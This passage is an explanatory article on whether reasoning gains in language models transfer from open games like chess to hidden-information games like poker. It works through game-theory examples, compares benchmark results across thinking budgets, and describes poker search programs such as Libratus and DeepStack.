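# Do reasoning gains carry over from open games to games with hidden information?

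## What hidden information changes and what carrying over would mean

Test-time reasoning is the computation an AI system spends on a decision after its training is over. A chess program does it by looking further ahead. A reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to think at length, does it by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. More of this computation has improved results in chess, mathematics and programming, where the solver can see the information it needs. Poker players and negotiators lack facts that other people hold, and those people want different outcomes. *Age of LLM* (2026), a test in which two language models fight each other under fog of war, criticizes most benchmarks for rewarding deep reasoning about a visible problem and leaving out planning against a hidden opponent. How much of the gain from reasoning carries over to tasks with hidden information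 is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because "carries over" can mean several things.

In an open game, which game theorists call a game of perfect information, every player sees the whole position and all past moves. Chess, Go and Connect Four are open games. In a game of hidden information, or "imperfect information" in textbooks, at least one player lacks a fact that another has, such as a card, an army unit or the lowest price a seller would take. A game that involves luck can still be open. In backgammon, for example, both players see the board and every dice roll.

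### Information sets and beliefs

An information set contains all the situations a player cannot tell apart given what they have seen. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with dice. Two players each roll two dice and show one. A player who sees the opponent show a 4 knows everything except the opponent's hidden die, so the information set contains six situations. For an observer who sees only the two shown dice, 36 situations are possible.

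In chess, every information set contains exactly one position. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player holding two cards before any betting faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. In Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board, information sets often contain a million positions and sometimes a billion, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025).

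Information sets matter because a strategy has to respond the same way to every situation in a set. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, an information set amounts to the record of what a player has observed and done. A player can act only on that record. In poker, for example, a player can't fold against strong hands and call against weak ones without being able to tell which the opponent holds.

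A player's belief assigns a probability to each hidden situation that fits what the player has seen, and poker players call this a range. For the covered die, the belief is one sixth per face until the opponent acts. After that, the right belief depends on how the opponent would have acted with each face. A belief about cards likewise always contains an assumption about the opponent's behaviour.

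### Equilibrium and exploitability

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker. In a general-sum game, the players' combined gain can depend on the outcome. For example, if a seller would accept anything over 40 and a buyer would pay up to 60, a sale at any price in between gives them a combined gain of 20, while a failed negotiation leaves them with no gain.

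A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, throwing each sign a third of the time. A strategy that picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a known average result, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium strategies generally don't give this guarantee in general-sum games. For example, two drivers approaching each other are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, but a driver who knows this still has to find out which side the other will take.

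Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses against the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with equilibrium play. Someone who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always throws paper. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, use a version that covers both players at once. Write A for the table of payoffs to the first player, and p and q for the two players' probabilities. The exploitability of the pair is then

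max over rows of (Aq) − min over columns of (pᵀA),

the most the first player could get against q, minus the least that p guarantees. It is zero exactly when p and q form an equilibrium. Because this version adds both players' shortfalls together, its numbers do not compare directly with exploitability figures for one player.

### A bluffing game with numbers

Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses Basic Endgame, a game that captures poker's central problem in one round of betting. Suppose two players each put half a chip into the pot, making a pot of 1 chip. One player, the bettor, then draws a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, with even chances, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor may check, in which case the winning hand takes the pot, or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the other player, the caller, may fold and give up the pot, or match the chip and compare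 hands.

The caller's information set after a bet holds two situations, a winning hand and a bluff. Say a share x of all bets are bluffs. Calling wins 2 chips against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 against a winning hand, so compared with folding it earns

2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1.

The caller should always fold if fewer than a third of bets are bluffs, and always call if more than a third are. At exactly one third, calling and folding are worth the same, so the caller can't exploit the bettor.

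A bettor with a losing hand can check or bluff. Checking gives up the pot and earns nothing further. A bluff wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c on average, which is zero when c is one half. Bluffing is therefore profitable on average if the caller calls less than half the time, and loses money if the caller calls more often than that.

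With even chances, the bettor bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones. That makes three bets in every four hands, and one of the three is a bluff. When only a quarter of hands win, *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* has the bettor bluff with one losing hand in six. Bluffs are still a third of all bets, and the caller still calls half the time. This proportion holds at other odds until two thirds of the hands are winners. From that point on, the bettor can bet every hand and the caller should fold.

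Here is what the bettor earns per hand on average, in chips and after subtracting the half-chip paid in, when half the hands are winners:

| Bettor's habit | Caller always folds | Caller always calls | Caller calls half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bluffs with half of losing hands | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always bluffs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

A caller who notices that the bettor never bluffs can fold to every bet, which cuts the bettor's average from 0.25 of a pot per hand to zero. In the last column, where the caller plays the equilibrium, all three bettors earn the same. Results against that caller are therefore a poor measure of skill, because they would never show that two of the bettors play badly.

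### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is a move that gives up expected winnings even against an equilibrium opponent. For example, checking a winning hand earns half a chip where a bet would have averaged a full chip. A frequency mistake is a sound move made too often or too rarely, such as never bluffing. In rock-paper-scissors, every mistake is a frequency mistake. Provost and colleagues test language models against a poker program that plays close to equilibrium and does not adjust to its opponent, and they acknowledge that such a match detects only value mistakes. A model could therefore improve on this test while staying just as exploitable.

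The distinction also explains why it is dangerous to look for the best move for each hand separately. Against a caller who calls half the time, checking and bluffing with a losing hand are both worth zero, so a player who considers each hand alone finds a tie. If the player always breaks the tie by checking, they bet only with winning hands, and the caller can tell from the move whether the hand is a winner. The calculation for the losing hand was correct, but a bluff works only because the same player would also bet with a winning hand. Zhang and Sandholm make the general point that the right action in one situation can depend on what the same player does in a completely different one. Provost and colleagues think language models make this mistake, reasoning about the hand they hold and ignoring the range of hands they might hold.

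A predictable player can still be hard to beat. Hold'em has 1,326 starting hands, and a player could always bluff with some weak hands and never with others, keeping the overall share of bluffs about right. The bluffs would still come at random because the cards are dealt at random. Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's Fog of War chess program, chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only when its calculations indicate that doing so is safe. A model that always gives the same answer to the same hand may therefore be exploitable, but this has to be measured.

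### Search and written thinking

Test-time reasoning comes in two forms, and Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, built both around one language model trained on board games. In what they call external search, a separate program builds a tree of possible continuations, concentrating on promising lines. It uses the model to generate the legal moves and resulting positions and to estimate who stands better, then uses those estimates to evaluate the move under consideration. In internal search, the model writes the tree itself as text in a single response, listing candidate moves, replies and values before choosing a move. More search made the model stronger, but all four of its games were open. Ordinary reasoning models resemble the internal version, but they write free text instead of following a fixed format,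 and the user sets a thinking budget, often as low or high effort.

Search in an open game relies on each position having one value that the program can work out without looking at the rest of the game. With hidden information, positions no longer have such a value. Brown and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is rock 40%, paper 40%, scissors 20%, and against an opponent who plays it, each sign is worth exactly zero. A chess-style program that looked one move ahead and used the equilibrium value after each sign would get zero for all three, and could not work out the 40/40/20 split from that. The value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) outlines a fix in which the value of a position is a list, with one number for each private situation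 a player might be in. This is why poker programs that search do so over beliefs.

Written thinking has no comparable theory, so its weak points have to be found by experiment. It helps to ask separately whether a model forms a good belief and whether it acts on that belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) trained simple statistical read-outs on the internal activity of three openly available models to predict hidden facts such as an opponent's card. In four of five tests, the read-outs were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. The paper also calculated that acting optimally on the decoded information would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. By that measure, the models had usable information but failed to act on it.

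Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, looked for the same gap using only the answers of three smaller models playing five miniature games. They asked each model for a move and, separately, for its belief about the opponent's hidden state. About a quarter or more of the probability in the stated beliefs would have had to shift to match the equilibrium belief. The moves fitted the models' own stated beliefs only slightly better than chance for two models (by 17 and 19 percentage points) and slightly worse than chance for the third. The two requests framed the opponent differently, which may account for some of the mismatch.

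More thinking could plausibly help with both steps, but it could also introduce errors. In Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker with six cards, *SAGE* (2026) describes language models that assume the opponent has one hand and later assume an incompatible one, although nothing has happened in between. Kingston and colleagues warn that a written explanation may be a justification added after the fact, so the evidence for which effect is larger has to come from the moves and their results rather than the transcripts.

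### Three questions that sound like one

A tournament can show whether stronger reasoners win more. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran one with twelve language models, 50 newly generated betting games and more than 40,000 matches. New games matter because models may remember how to play familiar ones. The 9-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues tested handled textbook games well when it could recognise them, but on unnamed payoff tables it came close to equilibrium in only 34% of games with two moves per side and 2% of games with five. Even with new games, a tournament ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models at the top also differ from those at the bottom in size, age and training data.

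Another test is whether the same model wins more with a larger thinking budget. The model has to play the same deals against the same opponents at both budget settings, so that any systematic difference in chips comes from the budget. Shadarevian and colleagues also ran this test, with 260 such pairs across four model families. It is the cleanest design of the three, but winnings alone miss frequency mistakes that the opponent fails to exploit, so a thorough version would also measure exploitability at both settings.

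Checking whether the gain is as large as it would be in an open game takes four measurements, at a low and a high thinking budget, each with the cards face down and face up. The two gains can then be compared by taking the difference between them. Ordinary chess and Fog of War chess are a natural pair because they have the same pieces and nearly the same moves. Since chips in one game and rating points in another can't be converted directly, the gains also need a common scale, such as the share of the distance from random to perfect play that the extra thinking covers.

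Even with a matched pair, somebody has to check that the hidden fact matters. *When Should a Language Model Change Its Move?* (2026) does this for a chess-like football game by calculating what an optimal player loses when one defender's square is concealed. For two equally likely situations, with V₀(a) and V₁(a) the values of move a in each, the loss is

G = ½[max V₀(a) + max V₁(a)] − max ½[V₀(a) + V₁(a)].

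In the bluffing game, suppose the caller faces someone who bets every hand. Calling is worth −1 against a winner and 2 against a bluff, and folding is worth 0. A caller who could see the hand would average 1 chip. One who cannot see it should call every time and would average half a chip, so hiding the hand lowers the caller's average by half a chip, which is G. If the same move were best against both hands, G would be zero and hiding the hand would not affect the caller's result. The formula assumes that the bettor's strategy is fixed, but a bettor who knew the cards were face up would stop bluffing. Between two equilibrium players, turning the card over is worth a quarter of a chip to the caller.

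Comparing scores across unrelated games is a poor way to test whether reasoning gains carry over. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, GTBench, in which language models failed at open games without chance but were competitive in games with chance. Luck narrows the gap between good and bad players, and would erase it in a pure coin-tossing contest, so this result doesn't show that models cope better under uncertainty.

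### Hidden facts, adapting opponents and clocks

When a system does worse in poker or StarCraft than in chess, the cause may be hidden information, an opponent who adapts, or time pressure. Some games have only one of these. Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, has hidden information but no opponent. Poker against a fixed program has hidden information and an opponent that never learns. Speed chess has time pressure but no hidden information. StarCraft, a real-time war game, can combine all three.

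Garrido-Merchán explains that when an opponent's strategy is fixed, a player can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary single-player methods. This no longer holds once the opponent is learning too. Against a caller who always folds, the bettor in the table does best by always bluffing, which earns half a chip per hand. If the caller notices and starts calling, always bluffing earns nothing. Opponent modelling, which means inferring how a particular opponent plays and adjusting to it, can therefore increase a player's winnings but also makes the player easier to exploit. It also needs evidence, and a single deal provides very little.

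Time limits restrict how much a player can reason. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at its extra high setting took 636 hours over 5,000 poker hands, or roughly seven and a half minutes per hand. Obscuro's human opponents in Fog of War chess had three minutes for a whole game, plus two seconds per move. An amount of reasoning that helps in an untimed test could lose such a game on time. Hidden information makes the shortage of time worse because there are more situations to consider. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and on each move it has time to reason from a random sample of a few hundred.

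## What reasoning buys in chess and other open games

Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly in chess than in any other open game, so chess is the baseline for comparison with poker and other games with hidden information. Some tests compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, and others run the same model at several thinking budgets. Both kinds of test show large gains from thinking, but the size of the gain varies with the model and with how the board is written down.

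### LLM CHESS

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On its turn, a model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves. A model lost the game if it failed three times to give a valid action or went ten exchanges without moving. Games that lasted 100 moves ended as draws.

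Against an opponent that moves at random, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average and non-reasoning models won 0.7%. A human beginner who knows how to give checkmate should beat such an opponent nearly every time. Much of the gap between the models doesn't reflect chess ability, because non-reasoning models lost 71.9% of their games through invalid actions and reasoning models lost 24.4% that way. But reasoning models still won about 60% of the remaining games, compared with 2 or 3% for non-reasoning models. Qwen2.5-Max, a non-reasoning model, followed the format perfectly but drew 29 of its 30 games.

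These averages leave out 35 models that scored zero because they broke the format in every game. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so reasoning training did not guarantee that a model could finish a game. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, took only 32% of the points on its own, counting a draw as half. Its score rose to 63% when a non-reasoning model read its suggestion and two from GPT-4.1 Mini, then issued the command, so R1 could evidently play better chess than its own score indicated.

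Scores for a single model at different thinking budgets are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of points won. Dragon is a chess program with adjustable strength, set here to its weakest level.

| Model and opponent | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini against random moves | 70.9 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Grok 3 Mini against random moves | 58.7 | – | 86.4 |
| o4-mini against Dragon | 30.3 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
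| o3-mini against Dragon | 10.6 | 39.5 | 67.7 |

At high effort, o4-mini wrote about eight times as much per move as at low effort. Each Dragon score comes from only 27 to 40 games, so the change in o4-mini's score from medium to high effort could be luck, though o3-mini's 57-point rise could not be. The high-effort scores against Dragon may be too low, because OpenAI's models sometimes failed to answer within ten minutes at higher settings, and Kolasani and colleagues counted those games as losses.

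The moves also improved. Kolasani and colleagues call a move a blunder if it cuts the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Mini, which does not reason, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low effort and 4.2% at medium, and its share of best moves rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Asking several copies of the model helped less. Three low-effort copies of o4-mini, with a medium-effort copy combining their answers, did slightly better against Dragon than a single medium-effort copy, but five did slightly worse.

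Changing the format could matter as much as changing the thinking budget. In the standard set-up, o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3% against random moves. When the prompt already included the board and the legal moves, so that it only had to choose a move, it scored 96.7%, about the same as at high effort in the standard set-up. Replacing the picture of the board with a one-line code raised the low-effort score to 95.0%. Grok 3 Mini gained 10 points from the simpler set-up and almost nothing from the one-line code. Without the list of legal moves, Grok lost 27 points and o4-mini lost 8. These are 30-game samples, but the swings are large enough to spoil a comparison between two games that use different formats. For example, a clumsy interface in a poker test could make it look as though reasoning gains had not carried over.

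Beating an opponent that moves at random also takes little skill. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. o3, the strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues tested fully against the chess engine Dragon, reached 758 on Chess.com's scale at low reasoning effort. The average player there is rated 611, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, is rated 2839.

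### Newer chess results

Those scores are out of date. By September 2025, Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* reported that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player. The latest figures come from a small independent project, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which includes models released up to November 2026. It rates o3 at 1334 and its top language model, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, at 2243. With a lead that size, Gemini would be expected to score more than 99% of the points against o3. Gemini's rating is based on 13 games, though, and could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449.

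The project also rates many models at several thinking budgets. On its scale, a random mover has 400.

| Model | No thinking | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 188 | 516 | 681 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 | – | – | 1430 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | – | – | 1072 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 1864 | 1996 | – |

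Most of these ratings have a margin of error of 100 to 200 points, but GPT-5.1 clearly gained hundreds of points from thinking. GPT-5.5 gained about 400 points from a little thinking and had no measurable gain from more, and its rating was close to a random mover's at every setting. GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off after medium effort. Even in an open game, then, a larger thinking budget does not reliably improve play. If a poker model stops improving at high effort, it might be levelling off in the same way, for reasons unrelated to hidden cards.

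Models can rate below the random mover because chessbenchllm also penalizes illegal moves. It supplies the board and the move history and allows one retry after an illegal move, but a second illegal move forfeits the game.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, is another oddity in the list. It is the best model that doesn't reason, and its rating of 1643 is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's at any setting. Memory is the most likely explanation, since the internet holds millions of recorded chess games. According to The Spectator's *LLM chess*, language models opened almost every game of a 2025 tournament with the Sicilian defence, presumably because people write about it so much.

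Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 computer-generated positions, each with one best move, to keep models from relying on memorised games. At its launch in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five human players each tried a sample of 20, and the top two solved 75%.

### Games no model has seen before

Inventing the games is a more thorough way to rule out memory. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) built gg-bench by having OpenAI's o1 write rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. In one, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and win by bringing the total to exactly 27. The researchers removed games that crashed, ran too long or were otherwise unsuitable, which left 126.

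The opponents were programs that had learned each game by playing against themselves and that simulated 100 continuations before each move. Verma and colleagues saved several versions of each program during training, found the pair with the most lopsided results, and used the losing version as the language models' opponent. They kept a game only if the winning version won more than 80% of the time, which showed that the opponent was beatable. On average, the winning version won 91% of the time.

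Each language model played 30 rounds of every game. The four non-reasoning models won between 7.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 9.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The three reasoning models won 31.1% (o3-mini), 32.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 36.3% (o1). The margins of error are five or six points, so the order of these three is uncertain, but the reasoning models clearly won more often than the non-reasoning ones. If we take the 91% as a ceiling, the reasoning models closed about 30% of the gap between the non-reasoning models and that ceiling.

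Invalid moves explain little of this gap, because the prompt listed the legal moves and most of GPT-4o's failures were ordinary defeats. But the prompt also told every model to reply with only a number, so non-reasoning models had to answer at once, while reasoning models could still think first. Non-reasoning models might have done better with room to write out their steps. The full gg-bench test cost $101 with GPT-4o and $2,547 with o1.

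gg-bench is not purely a test of open games, even though people might cite it as one. In Line Duel, players secretly choose cards that push a marker along a line. In Command Clash, they secretly choose between attacking, shielding and charging up. High-Low Battle and Number Clash have both players choose at the same moment, which also counts as hidden information because neither knows what the other has picked. That makes at least four of the 15 sample games that Verma and colleagues describe. Their scores are averages over all 126 games, so the gain of roughly 25 points mixes open games with hidden ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well score higher.

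### Kaggle's Game Arena

Game Arena is a public competition in which language models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a game where villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, launched it with Google DeepMind in August 2025. It began with an exhibition chess tournament between eight models. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reported that OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4.

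A knockout with so few games is weak evidence, so the official ranking has every model play every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said each pair would play more than a hundred matches. The first ranking used at least 40, with text input and no tools, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. o3 came first at 1686, and Grok 4 was rated 1395. o3 has thus been rated 758, 1334 and 1686 in three tests. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* notes that ratings from different pools of players are not comparable. o3's thinking budget may also have differed between the tests.

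Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. In poker, the top eight models played a tournament of heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. They played 900,000 hands, according to an interview title quoted by Big Al (2026) in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*. Kelly's post appeared two days before the final poker ranking was due and named no leader in poker. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* says Gemini took the top spots in "all rankings", but Kelly's post supports that only for chess and Werewolf.

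Poker contests outside Game Arena had other winners. GPT-5.2 came first among 17 models in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which ran 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. o3 won a five-day contest among nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Different formats and entrants could explain why the winners differ, so these results don't show that chess skill fails to carry over to poker.

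The same two Gemini 3 models lead both the chess and Werewolf tables, which is probably not a coincidence. If eight equally good models played both games, the same two would lead both tables about one time in 28. Whatever makes the Gemini 3 models good at chess therefore seems to go with being good at Werewolf, though it could be skill at following the format rather than reasoning.

Rankings also don't show the size of the gains. If extra thinking raised every model's chess score by 30 points and its Werewolf score by one, both rankings would stay the same, although almost none of the gain had carried over. Kelly's post gives no scores at different thinking budgets, so it can't show how large the gains were. A model can also rank first among language models without playing well. The best model that Provost and colleagues tested lost 16 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands to their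 near-equilibrium poker program.

Google owns Kaggle and enters its own models in Game Arena, so it has a stake in the results. Two of the eight models in the 2025 exhibition were Google's, and neither reached the final. The chess results can also be checked against chessbenchllm, an outside list. There, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, at their best settings, rank ahead of every other model released before February 2026. For Werewolf, Kelly cites only Game Arena's own table.

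## Poker programs that search before they act

Poker programs benefited from searching during a hand years before reasoning models existed. In 2015, four professionals beat a program called Claudico by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). This figure comes from *RL for LLMs* (2026), lecture slides by Noam Brown, who helped build Claudico and now works at OpenAI. In 2017, Claudico's successor, Libratus, beat four top professionals by 14.7 bb/100. Libratus had improved in several ways, but its designers considered search during play critical.

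In Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown described the goal of this search as an equilibrium that opponents could not beat even if they knew the program's strategy. The search doesn't look for the single best move.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most of these programs find such a strategy with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The program plays a huge number of practice hands against itself and keeps a score, called regret, for every action at every information set. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe the version behind Libratus. In outline:

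1. In the first hand, the program picks each available action with equal probability.
2. After the hand, it works out what each action would have earned, subtracts the average for its current mix of actions, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
3. In the next hand, it picks actions in proportion to their regret, leaving out any with zero or negative regret.
4. It repeats this many times and keeps the average of all the strategies it has used.

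Regret is called "counterfactual" because the program weights the regret in each situation by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there if the player did everything possible to reach it. The program can therefore also learn about situations that its current strategy avoids.

In the bluffing game from earlier, a quarter of the bettor's hands win. At first the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands, so 60% of bets are bluffs and calling earns 0.8 chips more than folding. The caller therefore starts calling every time. Bluffing now loses a chip, so the bettor stops. Calling then loses money, and after some more hands the caller starts to fold, which makes bluffing profitable again. Both strategies keep changing, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with one losing hand in six and the caller calls half the time.

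CFR can be slow. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gives the example of a choice between actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first round's average is so low that 0 and 1 both look excellent, and a popular version of CFR needs 471,407 rounds to settle on 1. Giving later rounds more weight cuts this to 970.

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for CFR to visit. Programs therefore solve a smaller game that groups similar hands into one "bucket" and rounds a bet of $101 to $100. The resulting strategy, called a blueprint, can have large weaknesses. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested four programs of this type and found that a tailored opponent could win more than 300 bb/100 from each, while folding every hand loses only 75 bb/100.

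### The coin-toss game

A poker program could fix flaws in its blueprint by searching during the hand, since it then has to solve only the part of the game it has reached. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small game to show why a poker program can't ignore the rest of the game while doing this, as a chess program can.

A coin lands heads or tails with even chances, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 if it is heads and −0.5 if it is tails, or let player 2 guess. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability h. Letting player 2 guess then earns player 1, on average,

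with heads: (1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h

with tails: h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1.

Player 1 can average zero by always selling, so the best player 2 can do is hold player 1 to zero. To do that, player 2 must guess heads with a probability h that never makes letting player 2 guess worth more to player 1 than selling. If the coin lands heads, 1 − 2h must be at most 0.5, so h must be at least a quarter. If it lands tails, 2h − 1 must be at most −0.5, so h must be at most a quarter. Player 2 should therefore guess heads exactly a quarter of the time. Player 1 could average 0.75 if player 2 always guessed heads, and 0.25 if player 2 always guessed tails.

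If the sale prices are swapped, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, the same two conditions become h ≥ ¾ and h ≤ ¾, and player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing stage has the same moves and payoffs in both games, so a program that searched forward from the guess would get the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one. To get both right, it must also use the sale prices, even though player 1 didn't sell.

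### Subgame solving

Subgame solving gets that missing information from the blueprint. The simplest method, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe, takes a belief from the blueprint and solves the rest of the game as if that belief were correct. In their example, the blueprint has player 1 keep the coin three quarters of the time when it lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. When player 2 has to guess, the coin is therefore heads 60% of the time, and the search solution is to always guess heads. Player 1 can exploit this by selling the coin whenever it lands heads and keeping it whenever it lands tails, for an average payoff of 0.75.

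A safe method gives the opponent, player 1, an imaginary choice for each side of the coin: enter the part of the game being solved, or take what the blueprint would have allowed there. In the example, the blueprint is deliberately poor. Player 2 gives up without guessing a quarter of the time, which allows player 1 an average of 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Player 2's new strategy has to keep player 1 at or below both numbers, so h must be between a half and three quarters. Player 1 can then average between 0.25 and 0.5 over the whole game, compared with 0.5 against the blueprint. The search can't make player 2 easier to exploit than the blueprint did, but it doesn't find the equilibrium, where h is a quarter.

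Libratus relaxes the safe method by giving less weight to hands the opponent could hold only after an earlier mistake, such as a seven and a two of different suits, which a good player folds at once. It also solves a new subgame whenever the opponent bets an amount missing from the blueprint, instead of rounding the bet. In a small poker game, this "nested" solving cut exploitability from 146.5 to 11.9 bb/100.

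Brown and Sandholm's 2017 experiments used poker games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives exploitability in bb/100. The larger blueprints have 30,000 buckets in the two-round games and 20,000 in the three-round game. The last column uses the search method that did best with 200 buckets.

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Larger blueprint, no search | 200 buckets with search |
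|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 8.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 28.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Three-round hold'em | 68.5 | 34.6 | 11.3 |

Unsafe search also did well in most of these tests, but in the large two-round game it raised the exploitability of the 30,000-bucket blueprint from 4.1 to 39.7. Extra computation with the wrong method can therefore make even a good strategy much worse under hidden information.

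### How much training search replaces

In a TED talk recorded in October 2024, *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, Brown said that 20 seconds of thinking helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The estimate probably comes from the three-round game in the 2017 paper, because Brown's 2026 lecture slides cite that paper and illustrate the value of planning with "a medium-sized poker game".

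The paper's measurements don't reach a factor of 100,000. In the two-round games, 200 buckets with search did about as well as 30,000 without, so search matched the effect of a roughly 150-fold increase in buckets. In the three-round game, using a hundred times as many buckets halved exploitability, while search cut it to about a sixth. Search therefore matched more than a hundredfold increase there, but estimating the exact factor requires extrapolation. If every further hundredfold increase also halved exploitability, matching search would take between 40,000 and 180,000 times as many buckets, depending on the starting blueprint.

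A factor of 100,000 is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from one game, but it isn't a measured result. The trend also can't continue that far from every starting point. A 2,000-bucket blueprint made 100,000 times larger would have 200 million buckets, but the three-round game has only about 55 million distinct hands at the stage where the search begins. The figure also isn't direct evidence about language models, since the blueprint was a table of strategies for groups of hands. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes to a 2025 interview with Brown, gives a lower range of 1,000 to 10,000.

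### Libratus and DeepStack

Libratus played the first two betting rounds mostly from its blueprint and searched from the third round on. To measure how much search added, its designers played several versions against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program. The blueprint alone lost by 0.8 bb/100, with a margin of error of 1.5. With its rarest actions removed, the blueprint won by 1.8 (± 2.1), and full nested search won by 6.3 (± 2.8). Search therefore added between 4 and 7 bb/100 against this opponent. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs by 1.2 and 2.4.

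Libratus played 120,000 hands against four human professionals over 20 days and beat each of them. Overnight, it computed responses to the humans' most common bet sizes that were missing from its blueprint. It made almost no attempt to exploit their mistakes, to avoid becoming exploitable itself.

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues developed at about the same time, solves the next part of the game afresh whenever it has to act, without a complete blueprint. Between moves it stores only its own range and a list of what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand. It searches only a few actions ahead, and beyond that a neural network estimates the value of every hand. The researchers trained its two main networks on 11 million random poker situations they had already solved. Each search takes less than five seconds on one gaming graphics card.

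Moravčík and colleagues proved that, if DeepStack considers every legal bet, its exploitability stays below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of CFR rounds per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Four times as much thinking halves the second term but doesn't affect the first, so a program with bad estimates can't think its way to equilibrium. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

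DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin in a study of 44,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm, who built a rival program, object that these professionals did not specialise in two-player poker, and that DeepStack had never been shown to beat earlier top programs head to head.

### Pluribus and ReBeL

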